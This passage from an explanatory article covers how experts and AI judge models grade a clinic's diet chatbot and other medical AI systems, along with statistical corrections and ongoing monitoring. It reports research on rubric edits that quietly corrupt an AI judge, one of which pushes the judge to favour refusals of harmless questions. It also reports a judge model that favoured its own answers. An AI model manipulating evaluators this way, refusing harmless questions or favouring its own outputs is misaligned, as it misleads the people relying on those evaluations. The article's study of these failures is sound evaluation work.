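They reanalysed scores that 15 people had given to news summaries from 19 sources, mostly AI models. T5 had the highest average score of the AI models. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the summaries written by people. One of them had received many of its scores from a harsh grader who mostly used the middle of the scale. The researchers call the result a proof of concept. They had to fit the statistical model separately for each source, and the resulting scales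 may not share a zero point, so the new ranking is not very secure.

Rasch analysis can also help to explain low agreement. *VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) asked vets and veterinary students how much harm could result if particular claims in AI answers were wrong. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.467. A Rasch analysis suggested that the graders used the five-point scale in different but consistent ways, so the team used the Rasch model to combine their scores. The method can also expose a faulty scale. In *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), nine language models agreed fairly well on whether social media comments called for violence (alpha was 0.758), but the thresholds between the five options were out of order, which means that at least one option was never the most likely choice.

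The basic correction removes only level noise. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticises the common assumption that a grader is equally severe with every case and from the first case to the last. More elaborate versions relax this assumption, but they estimate more values and so need more grades. The basic correction would change little for HealthBench, where the physicians' general strictness accounted for 2.4% of the variance. It would change nothing for the clinic's two dietitians, because they have the same pass rate.

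### Adding graders

Averaging several people's grades reduces all three kinds of noise, as long as their errors are independent. The previous section gave a formula for the reliability of an average of k grades, k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r), which is called the *Spearman-Brown formula*. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of medical AI in which clinicians' scores had a reliability of 0.43. Averaging the scores of three clinicians would raise this to (3 × 0.43) ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.43) = 0.69, and averaging five would raise it to 0.79. The table compares this with two figures from Jafari and colleagues.

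| Reliability of one grader | Three graders | Five graders | Ten graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 (clinicians) | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| 0.269 (psychiatrists, all qualities together) | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| 0.087 (psychiatrists, limits of AI) | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

The first few extra graders help the most. A study would need 42 psychiatrists to reach 0.80 on the limits of AI. Even that would only give a precise estimate of the average opinion, which can still be wrong if the psychiatrists share a mistaken belief.

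How many experts should grade each answer depends on what the grades are for. If the clinic has time for 600 grades a month and only wants the overall pass rate, it will get a more precise figure from 600 answers graded once than from 200 graded three times. It should divide the answers among the dietitians at random so that no single dietitian's strictness dominates the result. Several graders per answer are worth the extra time when a decision depends on a single answer, or when the grades will serve as expert labels for checking a judge model.

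### One correct label or a spread of opinion

All these remedies, except providing fuller information, try to produce a single grade for each answer through agreement, a ruling or a calculation. Some researchers think that settling on a single grade discards what makes expert judgement valuable.

The best argument for a single label is that people have to act on it. In the UK, a woman whose biopsy shows a harmless change in the columnar cells goes back to routine screening. If the pathologist sees flat epithelial atypia, she has a further procedure, usually followed by yearly mammograms for five years. Even when pathologists disagree, the hospital has to decide whether to do the procedure. El Sheikh and colleagues argue that pathologists must agree as far as possible so that patients receive consistent treatment. An editorial quoted by CLP accepts that breast disease is a continuum, but points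 out that treatment requires categories.

Many dissenting grades are also mistakes. If one dietitian in three grades an answer differently because they overlooked its advice to take extra insulin, the disagreement does not mean the answer is partly safe. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) develops statistical models that infer the most probable category from imperfect grades. The models account for each grader's accuracy and each item's difficulty, so a careless grader counts for less than in a simple vote.

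Those who would keep the spread of scores reply that an average can represent a view nobody holds. In Jafari and colleagues' study, one psychiatrist gave 170 answers a 4 for stating the limits of AI, and another gave 163 of those same answers a 2. The stricter psychiatrist gave high marks only when the chatbot reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. An average of 3 matches neither standard, so training or testing a chatbot on it means adopting a policy that no psychiatrist chose.

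The psychiatrists also disagreed more about answers on suicide and self-harm than about answers on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, so averaging their grades hides the most disagreement where mistakes could be most serious. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their clinical outlook before grading, and that strong disagreement trigger human review or more cautious behaviour by the chatbot. Borgohain and Mariathas add that including all the grades in a benchmark makes it possible to tell whether an AI model was wrong or its answer matched the view of a minority of physicians.

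Jafari and colleagues studied only three people, so they can't separate a clinical outlook from one person's habits. The psychiatrists also explained their grades only afterwards, when people may offer reasons that did not guide them. But the stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, which is far too consistent to be occasion noise. A Rasch correction would treat this as severity and adjust for it, although the psychiatrist was applying a definite standard.

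That standard could help settle part of the dispute. The psychiatrists would probably agree on whether an answer contains the reminder, since that is a yes/no criterion. They disagree about whether a chatbot should have to give it, and someone can decide that once for the whole system. A clinic that makes this choice should record who made it and why, because it favours one professional view over another, and patients may have opinions about it too.

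The clinic should keep every individual grade, whatever label it uses for decisions. An engineer can calculate a majority or an average from the grades at any time, but can't recover the grades from the average.

The clinic could mix the 20 answers on which its dietitians split with other old answers, and have both dietitians grade the batch again a month later without seeing their earlier grades. If a dietitian changes her mind about many of the 20, occasion noise is a large part of the problem, and a second grader or a rest will help more than a debate. The two should then discuss the answers on which they still differ, since some of these discussions will reveal an oversight, a missing fact or a vague criterion. If both dietitians still stand by their grades, a third can decide which grade counts towards the monthly figure. But if one of them believes that an answer could injure a patient,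 the clinic should investigate it even if she is outvoted.

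## Can an AI model apply the experts' criteria at scale?

The dietitians can grade about 200 answers a month, so nobody at the clinic reads the other 9,800. A judge model could apply their rubric to all of them in a few hours. Its grades are useful if they are close to what the dietitians would have given, or if the clinic at least knows how far off they are.

### Building and testing a judge

Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, set out a protocol for building a judge for a medical task. At the clinic it might look like this:

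1. The dietitians settle the rubric and grade 50 to 100 answers. At least two of them grade each answer independently.
2. An engineer divides the graded answers into a development set and a test set. All answers to the same question go into the same set, so that the test contains only new questions.
3. The engineer writes the judge's instructions and tries several models on the development set.
4. The best candidate grades the test set, and the engineer compares its grades with the dietitians'. The engineer also checks whether it favours long answers or answers from its own family of models.
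5. If agreement is too low, the engineer trains a model further on the development set and tests that instead.

The graded answers have to include enough failures. If 92% of the chatbot's answers pass, 100 random answers will contain about eight failures, too few to measure what share the judge catches. To add failures, the engineer can include answers from an older, weaker model. The dietitians should also grade before they see the judge's verdicts. Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) tested a tool that works similarly in *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*. Users pick the best output without knowing which model wrote it, and the tool then reports how often the judge made the same choice.

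HealthBench gives its judge the conversation, the answer and a single criterion, and asks for an explanation and a yes or no. The instructions, which Hisada and colleagues reproduce, include two rules to prevent predictable mistakes. If a criterion lists examples after "such as", the answer doesn't need to contain them all, so mentioning glucose tablets but not fruit juice is enough. If a criterion carries negative points, the judge has to decide whether the answer makes the error, not whether the answer is good. A judge that confused the two would write "yes" beside "advises extra insulin" for a safe answer, and the answer would wrongly lose 9 points.

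*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes software that also sends the judge a separate request for each criterion, so that a verdict on one is less likely to influence the next. With 12 criteria and 10,000 answers, the clinic would need up to 120,000 requests a month. The judge can also return "cannot assess". If the instructions include graded examples, the software balances passes and fails to avoid biasing the judge towards a pass. On 819 verdicts about students' chemistry answers, adding five such examples raised agreement with human graders from 78.0% to 80.7%, correcting 54 verdicts but making 32 correct ones wrong.

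### Choosing among several checks

It is hard to know in advance which wording of a judge's instructions will work best. EvalGen, the tool with which Shankar and colleagues observed criteria drift, tries several. For each criterion that the user approves, GPT-4 writes a number of candidate checks. Some are short computer programs, for example to count words, and others are instructions for a judge model. EvalGen runs every check on every output while the user marks outputs as good or bad. From these marks it calculates two figures for each check:

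- *coverage*, the share of bad outputs that the check fails;
- the *false failure rate*, the share of good outputs that it also fails.

EvalGen scores each check by the harmonic mean of its coverage and the share of good outputs that pass it, so the score is low if either figure is low. It keeps the highest-scoring check for each criterion, and the user can set a limit on false failures. EvalGen also uses the marks to choose which output to show the user next.

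The tests date from 2024 and used models that are now obsolete. Two of the researchers graded 100 product descriptions and found 49 of them bad. EvalGen used only 16 of these grades to choose four checks, which together caught 73% of the bad descriptions. SPADE, a fully automatic method, used all the grades but no human help in choosing criteria, and its nine checks caught 49%. Both methods wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions, so about 20 of the 56 descriptions that EvalGen failed were fine. On a second task, extracting facts from medical conversations, both methods caught only a third of the bad outputs, although EvalGen used three checks and SPADE used five.

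The improvement on product descriptions probably came mostly from letting people choose the criteria. With only 16 grades to choose between checks, the check that does best may just have been lucky. The clinic could use EvalGen's method to find a promising judge, but it would still have to test that judge on other answers.

### How closely judges match experts

OpenAI validated HealthBench's judge, GPT-4.1, on cases in which at least two physicians had decided whether an answer met a criterion. It used a measure called *macro-F1*. For each of the two verdicts, "met" and "not met",

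F1 = 2 × cases where both give this verdict ÷ (cases where the judge gives it + cases where the physician gives it)

and macro-F1 is the average of the two. The physicians decided that a criterion was met 77% of the time. A judge that always said "met" would therefore agree with them 77% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.44.

GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 for agreement with physicians, according to Borgohain and Mariathas. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the test on 3,000 examples and reports 0.707 for GPT-4.1 and 0.681 for physicians compared with one another. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for a newer open model, Gemma-4-31B, on the full set of 29,511 cases, against 0.672 for the physicians. These models agree with a physician about as well as another physician does, though that level of agreement is not very high.

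Judges with similar agreement can still give quite different scores. *MeditronFO* compared the scores Gemma gave one model with those OpenAI had published. Gemma's were 6.9 points higher on the whole benchmark and 11.6 higher on its hardest questions, but 6.4 lower on the part limited to criteria that several physicians had agreed on. A clinic that changes judges therefore has to regrade old answers before it compares scores from different months, just as it would after changing the rubric.

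In 2024, Szymanski and colleagues found a wider gap between the AI judge and the experts. They asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose the better of two answers to each of 25 questions in their field, and gave GPT-4 the same choices.

| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
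| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |

With 25 questions, the four-point gain from telling GPT-4 to act as an expert may come from a single question in each field. The explanations are more informative than the percentages. Dietitians objected to misleading claims about carbohydrates and to an answer that played down the dangers of a ketogenic diet for someone with diabetes. GPT-4 often failed to mention harmful or inaccurate advice like this. It also tended to treat the more detailed answer as clearer, while the experts wanted short, simple explanations.

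Judges have improved unevenly since then. Buckley and colleagues compared three leading models from early 2026 with physicians on five tasks. They counted a judge as agreeing with the physicians if its score differed from theirs by no more than one point on a scale from 0 to 5, or by no more than 10% of the maximum score on other scales.

| What the judge scored | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | PrecepTron | Physicians with one another |
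|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses for published hospital cases | 74% | 83% | 87% | 92% | 92% |
| Diagnostic reasoning, 19-point rubric | 28% | 68% | 30% | 61% | 67% |
| Decisions about treatment | 84% | 80% | 71% | 80% | 95% |
| Consultation notes | 82% | 78% | 75% | 81% | 77% |
| Diagnoses in an emergency department | 91% | 86% | 87% | 91% | 88% |

None of the three commercial models matched the physicians on every task. On the 19-point rubric, their average scores for the same responses differed by up to 17 percentage points.

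PrecepTron is the team's own judge, a much smaller open model that they trained further on physicians' scores. Training on 93 scored responses to just two cases raised its agreement on the 19-point rubric from 46% to 61%. Putting examples into the instructions was less reliable, and lowered the untrained model's agreement on consultation notes from 76% to 67%. A clinic with a few hundred expert grades could therefore consider training its own judge, which could run on the clinic's computers without sending patients' messages elsewhere. But such a judge learns the preferences of the people who graded its examples, including any mistaken ones.

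Hisada and colleagues report the most favourable recent result. They tested nine set-ups of current models on 997 verdicts about answers to Japanese patients. F1 ranged from 0.795 for GPT-6.1-Sol to 0.851 for Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, while two physicians scored only 0.756 against each other. This comparison somewhat favours the models, because the researchers scored them against labels in which they had already resolved the physicians' disagreements, but scored each physician against one colleague's labels, including that colleague's slips.

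An AI judge may also do well on individual verdicts but rank systems badly. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 US physicians compare answers from three general models and OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors. The general models then judged the same pairs. They mostly agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but disagreed on the order of the others. Averaged over five qualities, Kendall's tau between the judge's ranking and the physicians' was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8, −0.20 for GPT-5.5 and −0.07 for the three judges combined. The physicians ranked GPT-5.5 last on every quality, but as a judge it favoured its own answers, especially for accuracy.

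With only four systems, swapping two adjacent systems in the ranking lowers tau by a third, so these figures are rough. OpenEvidence also ran the survey, although an independent statistician analysed it. Buckley and colleagues looked for self-preference in three slightly older models and found no systematic pattern. The clinic can avoid the question by choosing a judge from a different company than its chatbot's supplier.

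An AI judge may agree with experts on one criterion but not on another. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and recommends validating a judge on each criterion separately. The dietitians could then keep grading the criteria the judge handles badly, such as, perhaps, whether an answer would frighten a new patient.

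### Is matching another expert enough?

Researchers often accept an AI judge once it agrees with experts about as well as the experts agree with one another. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) turns this into a rule. Three senior physicians and a judge graded answers to 159 items. The judge would pass if its macro-F1 was at least the lower quartile of the physicians' values, or if its 95% confidence interval included the physicians' average. The second condition makes it easier for a poor judge to pass when the test is smaller, because the interval is wider.

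Agreement between experts is a sensible yardstick for an AI judge because experts make mistakes too. Suppose each dietitian gives the correct grade 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Two dietitians will then agree on 82% of answers (0.9² + 0.1²). A perfect judge will agree with either of them on only 90%, so a clinic that required 95% agreement would reject it. A judge that agreed with the dietitians 82% of the time would be as accurate as they are, provided that its mistakes were independent of theirs.

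Two graders can agree equally often with an expert and still make different kinds of mistake. Suppose dietitian A passes 80 of 100 answers. Her colleague disagrees with her on 15, passing eight that she failed and failing seven that she passed, so the colleague's pass rate is 81%. The AI judge also disagrees with her on 15, but it passes 14 that she failed and fails only one that she passed, so its pass rate is 93%. Because the judge's mistakes are nearly all in the same direction, they add up over a month, whereas the dietitians' partly cancel out.

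Hisada and colleagues' AI judge changed 7.3% of its verdicts when it graded the same answers a second time by the same criteria. Repeated grading can average out this inconsistency, but it can't correct a judge that is consistently too lenient.

Overall agreement also gives every mistake the same weight. If one answer in 100 contains dangerous advice, a judge that misses all of these and gets everything else right still agrees with the dietitians 99% of the time. For the rule against extra insulin, the clinic should measure the share of dangerous answers that the judge catches, using a test set with plenty of them. Even a judge that catches 30 out of 30 could be missing up to about 10% of such answers in general.

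Even a judge that applies criteria accurately can give misleading grades if the criteria are bad. Hisada and colleagues had their judge grade advice on chest pain with a rubric that they had translated into Japanese but not otherwise adapted. It still required Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of 54 answers met that criterion. When they changed the rubric to require the Japanese number, 48 did.

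### Edits that look harmless

Editing a rubric can make an AI judge less accurate in ways that its test data doesn't reveal. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found edits that kept a judge's accuracy on the test data but greatly reduced it on other data. They call this *rubric-induced preference drift*.

In the most extreme case, the judge had to choose the less harmful of two answers. The researchers compared its choices with people's on a benchmark, representing the data used to validate a judge, and on a separate target set, representing the data it would grade afterwards.

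| Agreement with people's choices | Original rubric | Edited rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 68.6% | 70.6% |
| Target set | 82.6% | 54.7% |

The edit appeared to improve the rubric on the benchmark, but accuracy on the target set fell by 27.9 percentage points, to little better than guessing. In blind comparisons, people tended to prefer the edited rubrics to the originals. In one example, the new wording treated not engaging with a request as the safest course, so the judge began to favour refusals even when the question was harmless.

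The researchers had searched for edits with this effect. They gave a language model examples of the judge's correct choices on the target data, labelled as mistakes, and the model rewrote the rubric to fix them. Among the versions that did at least as well as the original on the benchmark, they chose the one that did worst on the target data. When they instead improved the rubric using the benchmark alone, accuracy on this target set rose to 85.0%, and in three other pairs of datasets target accuracy fell by 0.9 to 4.7 points. The 27.9-point drop therefore shows how much harm someone could do deliberately, and an honest revision would probably do far less.

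The usual precautions helped little in the extreme case. Accuracy still fell by 25.7 points with a majority vote of three judges and by 25.3 points with correctly graded examples in the instructions. Checking the rubric on a second benchmark made no difference. The main judge, Qwen3-14B, is fairly small, but the same edited rubric also lowered the accuracy of the much larger DeepSeek-V3 on the target set, from 73.1% to 54.3%.

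At the clinic, an engineer might add a sensible line to the rubric, such as "if in doubt, the answer should refer the patient to the clinic". If the test set is mostly recipe questions, the judge's agreement with the dietitians won't change. But the judge might start to pass answers that tell a patient with a low reading to phone the clinic without mentioning sugar. After every edit, the engineer should run the old and new rubrics on the same stored answers and list those whose verdict changed. A dietitian can read a sample of these in an hour. The test set also needs answers of every type that matters, taken from the clinic's own chatbot.

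### Correcting the judge's pass rate

Even a mediocre judge can help to produce a sound monthly figure if the clinic knows its error rates. Suppose that the judge passes 85% of all answers in a later month. The engineer knows from answers the dietitians have graded that it passes 95% of good answers and 50% of bad ones. If θ is the true pass rate, then

0.85 = 0.95 × θ + 0.50 × (1 − θ)

θ = (0.85 − 0.50) ÷ (0.95 − 0.50) = 0.78

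In a month with 10,000 answers, about 2,220 were bad. The judge failed only 1,500.

Epidemiologists have long used this correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. They call it the *Rogan-Gladen estimator*, after a paper from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to judge models in its usual form:

true pass rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

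Here *sensitivity* is the share of good answers that the judge passes (0.95), and *specificity* is the share of bad answers that it fails (0.50). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that the divisor must not be zero, as it would be if the judge passed good and bad answers equally often. When the divisor is small, small errors in the estimated rates produce large errors in the result.

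The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the answers the experts graded and the answers the clinic wants to evaluate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against reusing error rates measured on one model's answers for another's. Suppose that a new version of the chatbot is no better than the old one but writes more persuasively, so the judge passes 70% of its bad answers. The judge's overall pass rate rises to 89.5%. Using the old error rates, the clinic would calculate a true pass rate of 88% and wrongly conclude that the chatbot had improved by ten points.

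Rare events are also hard to measure, because a model's false positives can outnumber the real cases. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model decided whether pairs of items from different peer reviewers were similar. In a check against known answers, it wrongly called three of 94 dissimilar pairs (3.2%) similar. If it reports similarity in 3.2% of a large set, there may be no similar pairs in that set, and when the reported rate was lower than that, the researchers set their estimate to zero. The clinic would face the same problem if it used a judge's verdicts to estimate how often the chatbot advises extra insulin.

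### Combining expert grades with the judge's

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, takes a more direct route. The dietitians grade a random sample of the month's answers, and the judge grades the sample and all the rest. The difference between the two sets of grades on the sample shows how far to adjust the judge's figure. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula, which in words is

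estimate = λ × judge's pass rate on the rest + (experts' pass rate on the sample − λ × judge's pass rate on the sample)

Suppose the dietitians pass 78% of a sample of 200 answers, the judge passes 86% of the same answers, and it passes 85% of the other 9,800. If λ is 1, the estimate is 85 + (78 − 86) = 77%. The judge's grades suggest that the sample was slightly better than the month as a whole, so the estimate is a point below the dietitians' figure.

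The number λ sets how much the judge's grades count. When λ is 0, the estimate uses only the experts' grades. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the judge is badly biased. If the clinic chooses λ well, the estimate is also at least as precise as one based on the experts' grades alone.

The table shows the results the clinic could expect if the true pass rate is 78%, experts grade 200 randomly chosen answers, and the AI judge passes 95% of good answers and 50% of bad ones.

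| Method | Typical estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 85% | ±0.7 points |
| Expert grades alone | 78% | ±5.8 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 78% | ±9.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 78% | ±5.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 0.6 | 78% | ±4.9 points |

The estimate from the judge alone varies little but is biased. More surprisingly, the Rogan-Gladen correction does worse than ignoring the judge and using only the dietitians' 200 grades. The correction uses those grades only to estimate the judge's error rates. Because only about 44 of the 200 answers are bad, the estimated share of bad answers that the judge passes could easily be 35% or 65% when the true share is 50%. The correction makes more sense when the expert grades don't come from a random sample, for example when the dietitians graded a batch with extra bad answers.

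With λ at 0.6, prediction-powered inference is about as precise as 270 expert grades alone. That saves the dietitians three and a half hours a month, which is useful but modest. A judge that passed 98% of good answers and 10% of bad ones would reduce the margin to about 2.7 points, equivalent to almost 900 expert grades. The benefit depends on how well the judge tells good answers from bad, so improving the judge may help more than running it on more answers.

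Both methods assume the experts' grades are correct. If the dietitians all overlook the same fault, the corrected figure won't reflect it either. The engineer also can't use the same grades both to improve the judge and to correct it, because the judge would look more accurate on those 200 answers than on the rest. Prediction-powered inference requires a random sample from the month in question, which the clinic already draws for its pass rate.

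A correction calculated for the whole month's answers may be wrong for a particular type of answer. The judge could fail too many answers about recipes and pass too many about low readings, and the two errors would partly cancel in the overall figure. To report a separate pass rate for low readings, the clinic needs dietitians to grade a random sample of those answers.

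## How do experts keep a system in daily use under review?

Good results from the diet chatbot one month are weak evidence of good results the next, because the supplier may update the model, the clinic may replace a leaflet, or patients may start asking about fasting when Ramadan begins. The dietitians therefore need to regularly draw a sample of recent answers, grade it blind, sort the failures by cause, and have them fixed. They also need to grade again after any change that could affect the results. A judge model can grade the answers they don't have time to read, but they have to keep checking its grades against new ones of their own.

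### Why user ratings mislead

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons take little of the experts' time. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the ratings for AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes for errors at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. The clinicians rated 12.5% of the tool's 155,450 responses, and 94.5% of those ratings were thumbs up. Their opinion of the other 136,000 responses is unknown. The 1,069 thumbs down make up 5.5% of the ratings but only 0.7% of all responses, so the same ratings could support very different claims about the tool.

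Patients often can't tell good care from bad. Penda phones patients eight days after a visit and asks whether they have since gone to a pharmacy or another clinic. When physicians judged that the clinician had prescribed inappropriate drugs, 7.9% of patients had sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% when all the drugs were appropriate. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were content if they got the medicine they felt they needed, whether or not it was justified. They thought of this analysis only afterwards, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the calls. Still, a clinic that assumed patients who didn't go elsewhere had received good care would have drawn the wrong conclusion here.

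Ratings can still serve as a rough warning of problems. About 13% were thumbs down in the first two weeks, while Penda was still revising the tool's instructions. In later weeks, the share was between 4% and 7%.

### A random sample and a targeted one

Only a random sample gives an unbiased pass rate, but it contains few answers on rare topics. If 100 of the month's 10,000 answers concern low blood sugar, a random sample of 200 will include two of them on average, and none in 13% of months. The dietitians could instead spend their ten hours on 150 random answers and 50 chosen from complaints, thumbs-down ratings, rare topics and cases where the judge model's grade differed from a dietitian's. The margin of error on the pass rate would grow only from about 3.8 to 4.3 percentage points.

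The clinic has to calculate the pass rate from the random answers alone. Suppose 12 of the 150 random answers fail (8%) and 20 of the 50 targeted ones do (40%). Combining them gives 32 failures in 200, or 16%, twice the chatbot's estimated failure rate. The combined figure would also rise whenever the dietitians got better at picking out bad answers.

For grading, however, the software should shuffle the two samples together. It should hide which sample an answer came from, which version of the chatbot wrote it and what the judge model decided. A dietitian who knows that a patient complained will look harder for a fault. The software can also slip in some answers that the dietitians graded in earlier months. If they now fail answers they used to pass, their standard has changed, and a lower pass rate may come from that change rather than from the chatbot.

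### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose that after two months the dietitians have read 300 random answers and found no dangerous advice. If 1% of all answers were dangerous, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The true rate could therefore still be about 1%, which for this chatbot means 100 dangerous answers a month. Statisticians use a shortcut called the *rule of three*, which puts the upper 95% limit on the failure rate at roughly 3 ÷ n after n answers without a failure.

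| Random answers read, none dangerous | Rate still possible | Dangerous answers a month | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 | 5 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 15 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 150 hours |

Small audits can miss uncommon problems. Penda's quality team scored an early version of AI Consult on 100 random cases and found no harmful advice in the 99 it could assess, but the true rate of harmful advice could still have been as high as 3%. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues describe a later trial in which six family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most urgent warnings. The physicians judged 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and another 11 clearly so. The trial tested a newer version, and urgent warnings are not typical responses, so the first audit may have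 been right about what it covered. But an audit of 99 cases has about a one-in-three chance of missing a problem that occurs in 1.1% of cases.

Reading more random answers is a slow way to find rare dangers. The dietitians could instead read all 100 of the month's answers about low blood sugar in five hours. This would eliminate sampling error for that topic and month, though the dietitians could still make mistakes.

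### When a bad week is more than bad luck

Walter Shewhart, an American engineer, devised the *control chart* in the 1920s to tell factories when a process had changed. The chart shows the number of failures in each sample, with limits that chance alone would rarely cross. For n answers and a usual failure rate p, the usual upper limit lies three standard deviations ("three sigma") above the average:

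upper limit = n × p + 3 × √(n × p × (1 − p))

Suppose a larger service reviews 200 random answers a week, of which 5% usually fail. It expects 10 failures with a standard deviation of 3.1, so the limit is 19.2, and 20 or more failures signal a change. If nothing has changed, this will happen about once in seven years. A week with no failures would also fall outside the limits, and could mean the graders have stopped reading carefully.

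The chart detects sudden, large changes well. If the failure rate doubles to 10%, each week has a slightly better than even chance of giving the signal. If it creeps up to 7%, only about one week in 14 will. Pooling four weeks, with a limit of 59 failures in 800 answers, raises the chance of noticing that smaller rise within a month from 25% to 36%, which is still poor. The diet clinic has even less data. With 150 random answers a month and a usual failure rate of 8%, it expects 12 failures and needs 22 for a signal.

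Reading some answers every week, instead of one batch at the end of the month, can reveal faults sooner without extra work. If a new fault affects 2% of answers, a random sample of 38 has a 54% chance of including at least one faulty answer, and two weeks' samples have a 78% chance. A month-end batch would probably reveal the fault too, but by then about 200 patients would have received a faulty answer.

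If the system tells even one patient with low blood sugar to take extra insulin, the clinic should block that topic the same day and phone the patient, without waiting for the chart. Singapore AISI advises evaluators to name in advance the failures that are unacceptable however well the system does overall, and to fix the system and retest it until those failures are gone.

### Sorting failures by cause

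An engineer can't do much with the number 12 alone, so the dietitians should record what was wrong with each failed answer, and someone should then find out why. Penda's reviewers had a checklist for recording errors, on which they could mark, for example, that the main diagnosis was probably wrong, missing, too broad, or more specific than the evidence allowed.

For the second task, Penda took 12 patient safety reports that staff filed during the study and checked what AI Consult had done in each case. Seven concerned patients whose clinicians had the tool. In the other five, the tool ran without showing the clinician its warnings.

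| What the review found | Clinician had the tool | Tool ran silently |
|---|---|---|
| The tool gave a warning that might have prevented the problem | 3 | 3 |
| The tool missed the problem | 3 | 0 |
| The notes lacked the necessary information, or the patient left early | 1 | 2 |

A more capable model might have helped with the three problems the tool missed, but it would not have helped an infant who died after the tool had recommended oxygen. At the time, urgent warnings did not reliably appear on the screen.

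The diet chatbot's failures also call for different repairs. If the patient never mentioned insulin, the engineer can instruct the chatbot to ask. A dietitian can update an outdated leaflet, and a criterion that fails good answers can be corrected in the next revision of the rubric. The toast answer came from a search that missed the right leaflet. After correcting the search, the engineer should ask the same question in a dozen wordings, since the next patient may write "wobbly" instead of "shaky". The engineer then adds these questions to a *regression set*, a fixed collection that every later version has to answer correctly. Singapore AISI recommends preparing such a set before release, along with rules for how often to reassess the system and when to alert someone more senior.

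### When to grade again

Some changes make old grades a poor guide to the current system, or make new grades impossible to compare with old ones.

| What changed | What to grade |
|---|---|
| The model | The regression set and a new random sample |
| The chatbot's instructions, leaflets or search | Questions the change might affect, plus those with mandatory criteria |
| A clinical guideline or the rubric | Stored answers, under both the old and the new rules |
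| The judge model or its instructions | Stored answers, with both the old and the new judge |
| The patients, such as a newly admitted group | A random sample from that group |
| The dietitians | A shared batch, graded by old and new staff |

Putting the same questions to both versions makes a comparison more sensitive. Suppose the old version fails 10 of 200 stored questions and the new one fails 20. Both fail the same six questions, the old version alone fails four, and the new version alone fails 14. If the versions were equally good, each of the 18 changed results would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur about 3% of the time. The engineer can also read the 14 answers that got worse.

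A supplier may change its model without telling the clinic. If the clinic ran part of the regression set every night and had the judge model grade the answers, it would detect a large change by morning.

### Clinic visits in Kenya

Clinical officers, who complete three years of training and a supervised internship, provide most primary care in Kenya. While an officer types notes, AI Consult sends them to GPT-4o in the background and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must acknowledge a red signal before continuing. In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics.

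Korom and colleagues had 108 physicians grade a random sample of 5,666 visits from almost 40,000. The physicians saw the records without names and knew nothing about the tool or the study. They scored the patient history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, where 1 or 2 meant a clinically important error. After staff had a month to get used to the tool, clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. That is about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14.

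The physicians had video training, a reference example for each score and regular sessions for questions, but when two of them graded the same visit, kappa for whether there was an error was only 0.22 to 0.29. Agreement this low matters less when comparing thousands of visits, because grading mistakes unrelated to the tool tend to make a real difference look smaller. It matters more that the physicians saw only the notes. The tool prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end their notes had a median of 600 characters, compared with 490 without it. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect fuller notes rather than better care. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, also funded the study and took part in the analysis.

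For daily monitoring, Penda used a figure that took less work to collect, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red signal. It began at 35–40% both for clinicians with the tool and for those without it, so clinicians who could see the warnings were often not acting on them. Penda made the software faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The figure fell to 20% for those with the tool and stayed at 40% for the rest.

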